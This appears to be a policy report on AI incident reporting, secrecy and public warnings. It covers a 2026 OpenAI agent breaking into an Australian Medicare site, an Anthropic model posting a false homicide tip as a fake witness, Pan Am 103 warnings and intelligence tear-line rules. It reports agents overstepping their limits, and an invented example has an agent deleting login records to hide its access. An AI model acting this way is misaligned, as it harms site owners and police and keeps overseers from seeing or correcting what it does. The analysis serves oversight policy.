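Two incidents from the summer of 2026 did not reach the right people quickly even though they involved little to classify, which suggests that secrecy is not the main bottleneck.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved some data that wasn't public, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament:

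- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past agent activity.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** The agency confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the site offline.
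- **September 19:** The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the last of these dates came nine days later. The company had known about the breach for at least 29 days when it sent the email. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public inbox, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. At the hearing, Kwon apologized and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial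 information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

There were some signs of secrecy. A ministerial brief from September 18 used the word "classified" about the incident, though Information Age doesn't explain whether this was a security marking. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without agreement. By then the site had been offline for three days, so neither could have caused the earlier delay. The AI Safety Institute heard four days after the intelligence agency because staff had been busy confirming the flaw and repairing the system, and nobody had contacted the institute until a minister's adviser asked whether they had.

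The false tip to the Philadelphia police took almost as long to come to light. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On July 18 it posed as a possible witness and filled in a form on a page about an unsolved murder.

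When an Anthropic AI model sent the police a false homicide tip, their system marked it as spam, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A clearance would not have helped, because for most of the delay nobody knew that an AI model had written the tip.

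Reporting deadlines like those in the state laws would have shortened only the delay between each company noticing its event and reporting it. OpenAI would have missed California's 15-day deadline, while Anthropic would have met it but missed a 72-hour one. But neither event seems serious enough to count under the state definitions. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome such a requirement.

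These cases show that notification can take months even when nothing is classified, and that the largest delay can be the time before a company finds out what its own agent did. They don't show that classification is harmless, because both were accidents with no foreign spy to watch, and both are public. Outsiders would be much less likely to know about a case in which an agency held back a warning to protect a source. The election case is better evidence of the effects of classification, and in that case secrecy probably deprived the states of context more than it delayed them.

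### Should a civilian agency hear first?

The federal reporting process that Emil Michael is designing could send companies' reports to an intelligence agency, a civilian one, or both. The state laws already send reports to civilian agencies first, but nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a federal system that does the same. Under such a plan, a company might report to CAISSI or CISA on an unclassified system, and that agency would warn victims, other developers and the states.

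The main objection is that this would split the evidence between two agencies. A civilian analyst looking at the malicious web page wouldn't know that an intercepted message mentioned it, and an NSA analyst with the message might not see the company's report until later. The two agencies could give the company conflicting advice, or each could assume the other had told the hospital.

Most of the split is avoidable, because the civilian agency can copy an unclassified report to a classified network immediately, while anything moving the other way needs review. If a company reported to the civilian agency first and the agency automatically copied the report to the NSA, the NSA would have the same evidence, perhaps minutes later. The civilian agency could then act on the company's facts while the NSA decided what it could add.

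Even then, companies may not want to put details of an unrepaired flaw on an unclassified system that foreign hackers would want to read. They may also hesitate to report candidly if copies go to an agency that could use the flaw for spying, or to regulators who could penalize them. Hoefer points to recent work from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends finding ways to encourage early, candid reports and extending reporting to near-misses.

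States could also lose their own reports under a federal system. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require companies to inform the state. If Michael's process became mandatory and California accepted it, state officials could have to wait for a federal agency to pass on facts that companies must now send them directly. California could prevent this by accepting only federal rules that guarantee it a copy of each report.

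A civilian agency is not necessarily better at warning people than an intelligence agency. DHS, a civilian department, told the wrong officials in 2016, and Services Australia, also a civilian agency, left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half. An intelligence official can also put victims first. According to MeriTalk, Clayton has said that the task force told Anthropic to help the organizations its agents had affected and to patch their systems. Whichever agency receives the reports will need staff to read them at night and on weekends, and a current list of contacts in each state, including the people who run the affected service as well as its network.

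## What does secrecy do to public warnings and oversight?

Secrecy can keep a warning from some of the people at risk and prevent anyone outside the government from judging afterward how officials handled an incident. But classification is often only part of the cause. In the best-known case of selective warning, a 1988 bomb threat against Pan Am flights, the warning was unclassified. Most of the evidence on warnings comes from aviation, where the public could respond to a threat by taking another flight. Avoiding an AI system can be harder, because people may not know that their hospital or bank uses it.

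### The Helsinki warning

On December 5, 1988, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The embassy reported the call in a classified cable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then wrote an unclassified bulletin for US airlines, and the State Department forwarded it to embassies across Europe and as far away as Singapore. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) estimated that thousands of government employees saw it.

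The public did not receive the warning. A restriction quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988) limited the bulletin to airlines and airport security staff unless the FAA's security director approved wider release. At the embassy in Moscow, where staff usually flew home on Pan Am through Frankfurt, people who had read the warning felt they couldn't justify keeping it from others. The embassy told the FAA that it planned to post a notice, got no reply, and posted it on December 14.

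A week later a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. When news of the Moscow notice came out, many people concluded that the government had warned its own staff but not other travelers. The commission found that the notice had been available to most of the roughly 2,000 Americans in Moscow, including students, business people and journalists, though no journalist published a story about it before the bombing. Richard Gilbert, then the embassy's press attaché, recalls in *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (2023) that his office made sure a copy hung in the cafeteria, which reporters could use. The warning was still selective, because passengers in Frankfurt and London couldn't see it.

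Three days after the bombing, the Los Angeles Times reported that a dozen embassy employees had changed their travel plans. The commission could confirm only one such change, by a contractor who switched from a December 16 flight to one on December 18. Flight 103 carried 31 US government personnel.

The call turned out to be a hoax with no connection to the bombing. Finnish police had decided by December 10 that it wasn't credible, four days before the embassy posted its notice. Senior US officials accepted that judgment, so Americans in Moscow were reading a warning that some of their government no longer believed. The officials didn't tell the FAA, because they feared that airlines would relax their security.

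A more useful warning had gone out on November 18, when the FAA told airlines about a bomb that German police had found inside a Toshiba radio cassette player and urged them to match every checked bag to a passenger. The bomb on Flight 103 was also in a radio cassette player. A Pan Am official in Frankfurt found the warning on his desk ten days after it was sent, when he returned from vacation, and the commission couldn't establish whether the baggage staff heard about it. As with the election alerts of 2016, the information was unclassified but didn't reliably reach the people who could use it. The FAA later required airlines to acknowledge urgent bulletins within 24 hours and report what they had done within 72.

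### The "no double standard" policy

The State Department responded to the anger over Moscow with a policy of "no double standard". Under the 2012 version of its *Foreign Affairs Manual*, officials who tell the official American community about a security threat should generally share the same or similar information with private citizens who face the same danger. Gilbert adds that a law now prohibits officials from warning only selected travelers about a threat to civil aviation.

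Officials can comply with such a rule by telling everyone or by telling nobody, and the commission accepted both. It wanted threat information either to become public or to stay with people who needed it for intelligence or security work, and it recommended giving fewer people access. Raymond Smith, an official at the Moscow embassy, told the commission that he would have wanted his own family to know about the threat, and that he had asked himself what right he had to use the information if others couldn't. The commission replied that this dilemma was part of the job.

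The State Department's policy doesn't govern how CISA or the NSA warns people about AI, but its principle is easy to apply to those warnings. Suppose an agency learned of a dangerous flaw in an AI agent used by both federal offices and hospitals. Telling only the federal offices to switch it off would be a double standard. The agency could still tell the developer first without breaking the principle, because the developer needs the information to repair the agent for everyone, just as the airlines needed the bulletin to protect their passengers.

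Sharing information with selected companies is a harder case. The commission criticized a State Department bulletin board that gave unclassified security information, including news of the radio cassette bombs, to US companies with substantial business overseas but not to individual travelers. Small AI developers could make the same complaint if the government regularly briefed only the six companies that signed the White House accord.

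### The duty to warn

Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, requires US intelligence agencies to warn people whose lives are in danger. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper signed it in July 2015, and the Federation of American Scientists still listed it in July 2026.

The duty to warn applies when an agency acquires "credible and specific information" about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The target can be a person, a group, an institution, a business or another place. The agency must warn the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them, whether or not the victims are American. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and another decides whether to waive the duty.

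The directive lists these examples of acceptable reasons for a waiver:

- The victim, or whoever protects the victim, already knows about the threat.
- The victim is at risk only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- The agency reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or involved in violent crime.
- A warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods or operations.
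- The information came from a foreign partner, and a warning would unduly endanger that partner's people, sources or operations.
- There is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

If none of these reasons applies, agencies must warn when in doubt. They can deliver the warning anonymously if that is the only way to protect a source. When time is too short to consult the FBI or the agency that collected the information, they can warn first and report it within five days. But the directive gives victims no right they can enforce in court, and the agencies keep the records of their own waivers. Somebody who was never warned would probably never learn that an agency had considered warning them.

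The duty wouldn't help the engineers in the running example, because an agent that copies files doesn't threaten anyone's life. Soon after the directive came out, *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a post on the blog emptywheel, raised the question of whether the duty covers ordinary hacking. Under the directive's definitions, stealing data or money doesn't trigger it. An attack that shut down a hospital's ventilators could, if the agency had specific information about which hospital was at risk.

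The directive doesn't mention AI, so whether it covers a system that nobody directs is open to interpretation. It defines intentional killing as "deliberate" killing, which probably doesn't describe an agent whose actions happen to cause a death. The definition of serious bodily injury doesn't mention intent, so one could argue that the duty applies when an agent is about to injure people. But the threat must be "directed at" somebody, and the directive refers throughout to an "intended victim". An agent that had singled out a particular hospital would fit this wording better than one shutting down equipment at random. The safest reading is that the duty doesn't clearly cover control incidents. An agency could still choose to warn people, and revising the directive to cover physical danger from any cause would remove the doubt.

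### When does a warning help?

Officials have good reasons not to publicize every threat. US airlines received 6,322 bomb threats from 1980 to 1989, and none led to an explosion or the discovery of a real bomb. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism expected that announcing them all would encourage hoaxers to make more and teach the public to ignore warnings. A false alarm can also drive passengers away. In December 1989 Northwest Airlines announced a threat against a flight from Paris to Detroit and let passengers rebook without penalty. Nothing happened, but only a small fraction of the roughly 130 people with reservations took the flight.

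An unrepaired software flaw, like those in PHP, is another reason to delay a warning. An AI warning could also produce copycats more directly than a bomb threat does. If the warning quoted the hidden instructions that hijacked an agent, anyone could paste them into another web page.

The commission concluded that the government should warn passengers when a threat is credible, passengers can use the information to reduce their risk, and officials aren't sure they can stop the threat. A threat can be specific enough for security staff to act on but useless to travelers. The table applies this distinction to four of the commission's examples, two of them hypothetical.

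| Threat | What could security staff do? | What could travelers do? |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb on one Northwest flight on December 30, 1989 | Search that flight thoroughly | Take another flight |
| Three named bombers somewhere in Europe or Asia within a month (hypothetical) | Watch for their names and passports | Very little |
| An attack somewhere in Western Europe around February 11, 1990 | Be more alert | Very little |
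| A bomb on one of about 50 flights from Madrid to New York (hypothetical) | Search bags, but probably miss the explosive | Choose another airline |

The commission thought the last case justified a public warning. Security measures would probably fail, and canceling a month of flights seemed unreasonable, but passengers could easily protect themselves.

A useful AI warning must also name the danger and say what to do about it. "AI agents may be at risk" resembles the February 1990 threat advisory, which gave neither a target nor a method. "Block this web page" helps a network administrator but not a patient, who might need to know that a particular hospital's AI agent has been changing prescriptions and that she should confirm her dose with a pharmacist. None of these warnings has to include who is behind the problem or how the government found out.

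The commission wanted identifiable officials to be responsible for deciding whether to warn the public, with the State Department handling threats abroad and the Justice Department those at home. Public descriptions of the Super Intelligence Force don't specify who would make that decision in an AI incident.

### CAISSI stops publishing its evaluations

Before June 2026, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISSI, published assessments of what AI models could do. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that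 many agencies were working together, but gave no reason for the halt.

Nobody has publicly said that the assessments contained classified information. The order calls for a classified benchmark, and published scores might have helped outsiders work out what it tests. But the Journal's sources described a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials interpreted the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control, and thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. If implementing the order was the only reason for the halt, it might have ended once the voluntary framework was finished in early August, but CAISSI still hadn't resumed publishing its research by November.

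On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the center test their models before release. Within a week, the web page with the details had disappeared, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources said the White House had ordered its removal.

CAISSI has continued to test models privately, and in October it helped write the public guidance on control incidents. But the public now gets less independent information about particular models. If a hospital's agent misbehaved, its technicians could read CAISSI's general advice but not its test results for the underlying model.

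Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In November the AP, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, said officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, having lost two since April.

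Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the task force shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He argues that this approach neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Toh also worries that relying on companies to police themselves weakens independent checks, and says decisions this consequential "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

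Others argue that working closely with the White House could raise the center's profile and perhaps its funding. There is some evidence that it needs both. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable model days before the government restricted access to both, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. The test results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Even if the center publishes excellent reports, it provides little oversight if decision-makers don't listen to it.

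But a testing body can be close to the head of government while the public learns about some of its findings. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute advises the prime minister, and Transformer points out that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic describe several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISSI. That difference may be mostly a matter of money, since the British institute has six to eight times CAISSI's budget.

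### What information requests and closed briefings leave out

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its exemptions cover much more than classified information. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested records about the voluntary AI framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argued that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no outside oversight. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the group also sought an injunction to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records.

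On October 30, the government refused to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The details come from *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which appeared on a little-known site, Bot Mutiny, and describes the government's letter and list of records. Officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

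The government cited three exemptions for the framework: Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information; Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps secret; and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and legal advice. If the article is accurate, the government now claims that at least part of the framework is classified, so the benchmark is no longer the only arrangement with a known classification claim. Even if that part were declassified, the other two exemptions could still prevent its release.

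Agencies are supposed to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Officials said none of the 60 pages had any such part. That is hard to reconcile with a voluntary procedure that companies are supposed to follow, though a judge could examine the pages and decide whether the officials are right. The list helps the public a little by confirming the framework's title, date and length.

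The act doesn't cover records that a company never gave to the government, and courts have held that it doesn't apply to White House bodies whose only job is to advise the president. The Super Intelligence Force may be one of these bodies, although copies of its papers at the FTC or the Pentagon could still be open to a request.

Congress can also get secret information through closed briefings. Members can hear classified information because of their office, but their aides need clearances. Suppose a senator learned in a closed session that an agency had known about the malicious web page for a week before telling the engineers. Under Senate rules she couldn't repeat this at a public hearing, and she couldn't ask an uncleared AI researcher whether a week's delay was reasonable. The officials giving the briefing would also choose what to include. She could press for changes to the law or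 the agency's budget, but voters might never learn why she wanted them.

In an August 3 letter about how the administration restricts access to AI models, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified response "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. This is a better arrangement because officials have to write down what they can say publicly before putting the rest in the annex. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anything similar. Hickok also notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

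### The breach of November 2026

In late November, news organizations reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that intelligence agencies use to study open-source intelligence, which is publicly or commercially available information. The breach affected at least the CIA, the intelligence director's office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A summary by the TV station WPXI (2026) attributes almost all the main facts to unnamed officials and other anonymous sources.

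These sources said the hackers had probably used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released to the public in July. If so, the attack was an AI incident in which people misused a tool meant for defense. The engineer's nationality doesn't show who carried out the attack, because anyone could get the tool.

On the record, the intelligence director's office said only that there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". The CIA didn't respond to press questions, according to Business Today, and it remained unclear what the hackers took or how they got in. People had to rely on leaks for the facts they needed to assess the official reassurance. Anonymous officials may be telling the truth, but they can leave out whatever is embarrassing, and nobody can call them to a hearing.

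The agencies may have had good reasons to say little, such as an intruder they were still watching, although one source told the New York Times that the problem had been resolved. They may also have warned other organizations privately. But the public accounts contained no indicators, so a company worried about Artex could not have used them to search its own network. The breach also put Clayton in an awkward position, because he leads the task force that tells AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and his own office was one of the victims.

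### Public inquiries after an incident

The Cyber Safety Review Board showed that the government could investigate a sensitive intrusion and publish a useful account of it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the board in 2022 to explain major cyber incidents, somewhat as crash investigators explain airline accidents. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies.

The board's best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, came out in April 2024. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof of identity and read email at 22 organizations. Their targets included the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and blamed a series of errors and a weak security culture at Microsoft.

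The inquiry also led Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later found that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The State Department had discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft at the time sold only with a more expensive subscription. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as a standard feature. Customers could benefit from this change without learning any government secrets.

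The board couldn't force companies to give evidence, and some of its private members worked for competitors of the companies under review. The Microsoft inquiry took almost eight months, so it couldn't replace a prompt warning. An intelligence agency's mistakes are also harder to write about publicly than a company's, because the account may reveal a source. Still, the report is good evidence that public inquiries can work when the affected company holds much of the relevant information, as AI developers usually do.

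In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The department said it wanted to avoid misusing resources and to focus on national security. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and had published no findings about it. It isn't clear whether the department has since appointed new members.

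No similar public board appears to be responsible for AI incidents. The outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack worked on a limited set of questions agreed with OpenAI. A public board could have chosen its own questions, but without the power to demand evidence, it would still have depended on OpenAI for answers.

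## How does a tear-line report work?

A tear-line report is a secret report with a separate passage that more people may read, because the writer has left out how the agency got the information. The name comes from paper reports, which had a line showing where an official could tear off the releasable part to pass it on. A public inquiry like the one into Microsoft's stolen signing key takes months, but an agency can write a tear-line on the day it learns of a threat. Outsiders can't easily tell how often agencies write them that quickly. The public evidence comes from cyber defense, and none of it concerns an AI incident.

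### Who writes it, and what comes out

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set the tear-line rules for all US intelligence agencies. Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (September 2012), sets out the procedure. Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), covers how analysts should write reports that other people can reuse. Both still appear in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list with a notice that the policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists lists no later version of either, so both are probably still in force.

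The agency that classified the information, called the originator, writes the tear-line and approves its wording. Under Directive 209, any report that contains threat information should generally include one. A tear-line is mandatory if the originator has also reserved the right to approve further distribution, except for some products, including the president's daily briefing and finished analyses that combine several kinds of intelligence. An intercepted message about a threat to a hospital would therefore normally come with a tear-line. An analysis that compared the message with an AI developer's logs might not, although other agencies could ask for one.

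A tear-line may be unclassified, or it may only lower information from Top Secret to Secret or loosen the limits on sharing it. But if a threat report that nobody has evaluated yet identifies particular Americans, domestic targets, US locations or methods of attack, its tear-line must be unclassified. The tear-line must also describe the source's credibility, as "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for that judgment and "undetermined" if it doesn't.

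The writer may leave out eight kinds of information, including details that identify a source, covert operations, and material that a foreign government shared under restrictions. The list also includes all sensitive compartmented information, which covers many intercepts. An agency could therefore follow the directive fully and still omit most of what an engineer needs.

Directive 208 limits how much the writer can change what remains. The facts, the judgments and the degree of confidence must match the secret version, so an official can't turn "possibly" into "probably" to make hospitals pay attention. When two reports contain similar information of similar credibility, analysts should use the one with the lower classification. For example, if a hospital had already published the account names an attacker was using, the analyst should cite the hospital rather than the intercept.

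### How it travels, and how to ask for more

The FBI and the DHS intelligence office send tear-lines on homeland security and terrorism to state, local and tribal police and to emergency responders. Directive 209 allows agencies to give threat information to other organizations outside the federal government, and Directive 208 encourages them to share it with companies where law and policy permit. Neither directive sets up a regular channel to AI developers.

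An agency that wants a tear-line, or a fuller one, asks the originator's designated contact and explains who will receive it and why. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. If an AI agent were getting into four more hospitals a day, as in the earlier invented example, it would reach four before the deadline for an urgent request and 28 before the deadline for a routine one. If the originator refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency. Agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. The directive sets no deadline for either appeal.

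These request rules apply between intelligence agencies. Hospitals, AI developers and CISA aren't intelligence agencies, so they would apparently need the FBI or the DHS intelligence office to ask on their behalf. The requesting agency may suggest wording, and the originator must look for ways to accommodate it. An engineer could use this by asking a narrow question, such as whether the stolen accounts have anything in common. An official may find that easier to approve than a request for "everything you know about the agent".

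### An invented example

Suppose an intelligence agency is watching the criminals who stole the hospital passwords that the AI agent is using. Every detail in the two passages below is made up.

> **SECRET.** On Monday, in a private chat room, a member of a criminal group told a buyer that the group had stolen 212 hospital passwords from a billing contractor. All the account names begin with "billsync-". The member complained that an AI agent had found the list on the group's unprotected server, at 203.0.113.40, and was already using the passwords. He has seen the agent create an administrator account after logging in, then delete the record of the login. The buyer plans to start using the passwords on Friday.

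> **UNCLASSIFIED.** An AI agent is using stolen passwords to enter US hospital networks. The account names begin with "billsync-". After logging in, the agent has created administrator accounts and deleted records of its logins. Criminals also have the passwords and plan to use them soon. Hospitals should disable the "billsync-" accounts and look for administrator accounts they did not create. The source is potentially credible.

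| Fact in the Secret version | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's conversation in the chat room | Removed | It identifies the source |
| The group and its buyer | Blurred to "criminals" | Few people know that a sale is under way |
| The theft from a billing contractor | Removed | The contractor hasn't discovered it yet, though the FBI could warn the contractor separately |
| The number of passwords, 212 | Removed | Probably only the group and its buyer know it |
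| Names beginning with "billsync-" | Kept | Hospitals can't act without it, and could have found it in their own records |
| The agent's use of the passwords | Kept | Any affected hospital might have noticed it |
| The server's address | Removed | Few people outside the chat room know it |
| New administrator accounts and deleted records | Kept | A hospital could have seen these too |
| The buyer's plan to start on Friday | Blurred to "soon" | The exact day would point to the conversation |

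A hospital administrator with no technical training could forward the tear-line to her network staff and ask them to disable every matching account that afternoon. She could also arrange another way to exchange bills while the accounts were off. But she wouldn't know about Friday, so if disabling the accounts would disrupt billing, she might reasonably wait until the weekend, when the buyer would already be inside.

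The AI engineer could stop the agent from using any account name with that prefix, then search its logs for the first time the prefix appeared. The logs should show the agent opening the list on the criminals' server. She would then have the address that the agency removed, taken from her company's own unclassified records. A short tear-line can be enough for a developer with good logs, because she only needs to know what to search for. She could do very little with the tear-line if somebody were running a downloaded copy of the agent elsewhere.

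### When a tear-line fails

A more cautious official might also have cut the prefix, leaving a warning that criminals and AI agents may be using stolen passwords against hospitals. The administrator could then only remind her staff to be careful, and the engineer would have nothing to look for. The 2016 election alerts, by contrast, listed addresses to search for but didn't explain why they mattered.

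Even a well-written tear-line can arrive too late. For an imminent threat, Directive 209 requires agencies to prepare the tear-line as soon as they recognize the danger, but its deadlines apply only to the originating agency. The FBI or DHS still has to find the right person at each hospital, and that person has to read the message.

The third danger is exposing the source. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024), a paper from the intelligence agencies' university, relays a warning from former intelligence officials that adversaries can sometimes "work backward" from released facts to find the source. They may then feed it false information. The criminals in the example could put a different fake account name in each buyer's list. If one of those names appeared in a government warning, they would know which conversation had leaked.

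The timing of a warning can expose its source even when the text doesn't. If the warning came out an hour after the chat on Monday, the group would probably suspect that the chat room was the source. The agency could wait until a hospital reported the same accounts and then credit the hospital, but the agent would keep breaking into others in the meantime. Pfaff and Ripley suggest releasing the main conclusions without the raw reports behind them. That works well for a company deciding whether to evacuate its staff from a country, but an engineer often needs details from the raw report, such as a prefix.

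### Why an AI fault is harder to sanitize

A malicious network address is about the easiest secret to release. It is short, it means the same thing on every network, and a defender can block it without knowing anything else. Several victims may also have recorded it, so publishing it doesn't necessarily point to a spy as the source.

An AI fault may have no such detail. Suppose an AI agent reads a customer's complaint and saves a note about it. The next day a second agent mistakes the note for an instruction, asks for wider access, gets it, and starts trying passwords. No step looks alarming by itself, so engineers need the whole sequence. If the tear-line left out the note, engineers who tried to reproduce the fault would see two agents behaving normally. If it included every step in order, the affected company would recognize the incident, which is a problem if the agency learned of it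 by spying on that company. An attacker could also use the full sequence as instructions.

The same steps may have no effect on another model or with different tools, so the tear-line would have to name the model and describe its setup. Each of these details would narrow down where the information came from.

The best-known public comparison is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American infrastructure networks. It relied mostly on tools already installed there, so defenders had few suspicious programs to look for and had to recognize its behavior. On May 24, 2023, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies listed commands the hackers had used, including some for copying a network's password database and redirecting traffic, and identified which logs defenders should check. They also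 cautioned that administrators run many of the same commands for ordinary reasons.

Agencies can therefore publicly describe hackers' behavior in enough detail for engineers to use. But private companies had seen the activity too, and Microsoft published its own account the same day, so the advisory didn't necessarily reveal an intercept. Nobody outside the government knows how much of the advisory came from classified intelligence. The advisory also came well after the hacking began. In February 2024 the agencies reported that the hackers had kept their access to some victims for at least five years.

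For an AI fault, an agency might avoid the problem by reproducing the fault on a different system and publishing the test instead of the incident. Engineers could then run the test on their own agents to see whether the agents fail. Someone would still have to review the test before release, because the idea for it came from a classified report. The agency might also be unable to reproduce the fault. No agency appears to have announced doing this.

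### Automated Indicator Sharing

DHS has tried to speed up warnings by sending indicators, such as malicious network addresses, straight from one computer to another. CISA, which is part of DHS, set up Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Agencies and companies send in unclassified indicators, software checks them for personal information, and the system passes them to the other participants without naming who sent them. The service is free to join and costs CISA about $1 million a month, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general. The audit includes these figures, which count defensive measures along with indicators:

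| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume depends heavily on a few participants. It fell sharply in 2022 after one federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part over what The Record reported as unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 largely because one cybersecurity company joined and supplied 89% of the indicators open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The 2024 total adds up separate collections, so it probably counts many indicators twice.

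Quality has been a longer-running complaint. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made limited progress in improving quality during 2019 and 2020. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out doubtful ones. But participants told CISA that they still struggle to pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry, and some security equipment can hold only a limited number. A hospital would benefit more from fifty addresses that attackers were using against hospitals than from ten million unsorted ones.

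The evidence on delay is weak. The 2025 audit concluded that CISA had shared indicators on time, but it checked only 34 of the more than 11 million that the system carried over two years. It describes the sample as random in one place and as chosen by the auditors' judgment in another, and it gives no times in minutes or hours. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those interviewed found the service useful, though people who reply may like it more than those who don't. The audit doesn't measure how many attacks the service stopped.

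CISA used to share classified indicators as well. In 2023 it gave 2,315 of them to a small number of infrastructure companies through a separate service, which it shut down that December. It shared none in 2024, having decided that classified indicators were "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted". CISA's experience is a reason to release usable facts rather than build secure equipment to deliver secret ones, though it doesn't show that the intelligence itself was worthless.

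Someone still has to get the usable fact out of the classified system. CISA and other agencies had plans in 2023 to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held on classified systems, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO doesn't report whether they finished. Even if they did, automatic sharing works much better for addresses and file fingerprints than for the sequence of actions behind an AI fault.

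### The 2015 information-sharing law

Tear-lines are based on the intelligence director's own directives, but Congress has also passed a law on sharing cyber warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the secretaries of homeland security and defense to issue joint procedures for sharing what the government knows about cyber threats. The U.S. Code section *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires these procedures to promote timely sharing of classified threat indicators with people who hold clearances, of indicators that officials can declassify, and of unclassified indicators with anyone relevant. The procedures must also include a way to tell recipients when an indicator turns out to be wrong. But the law doesn't force an agency to declassify any particular fact, so a hospital couldn't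 use it to demand the address of the criminals' server.

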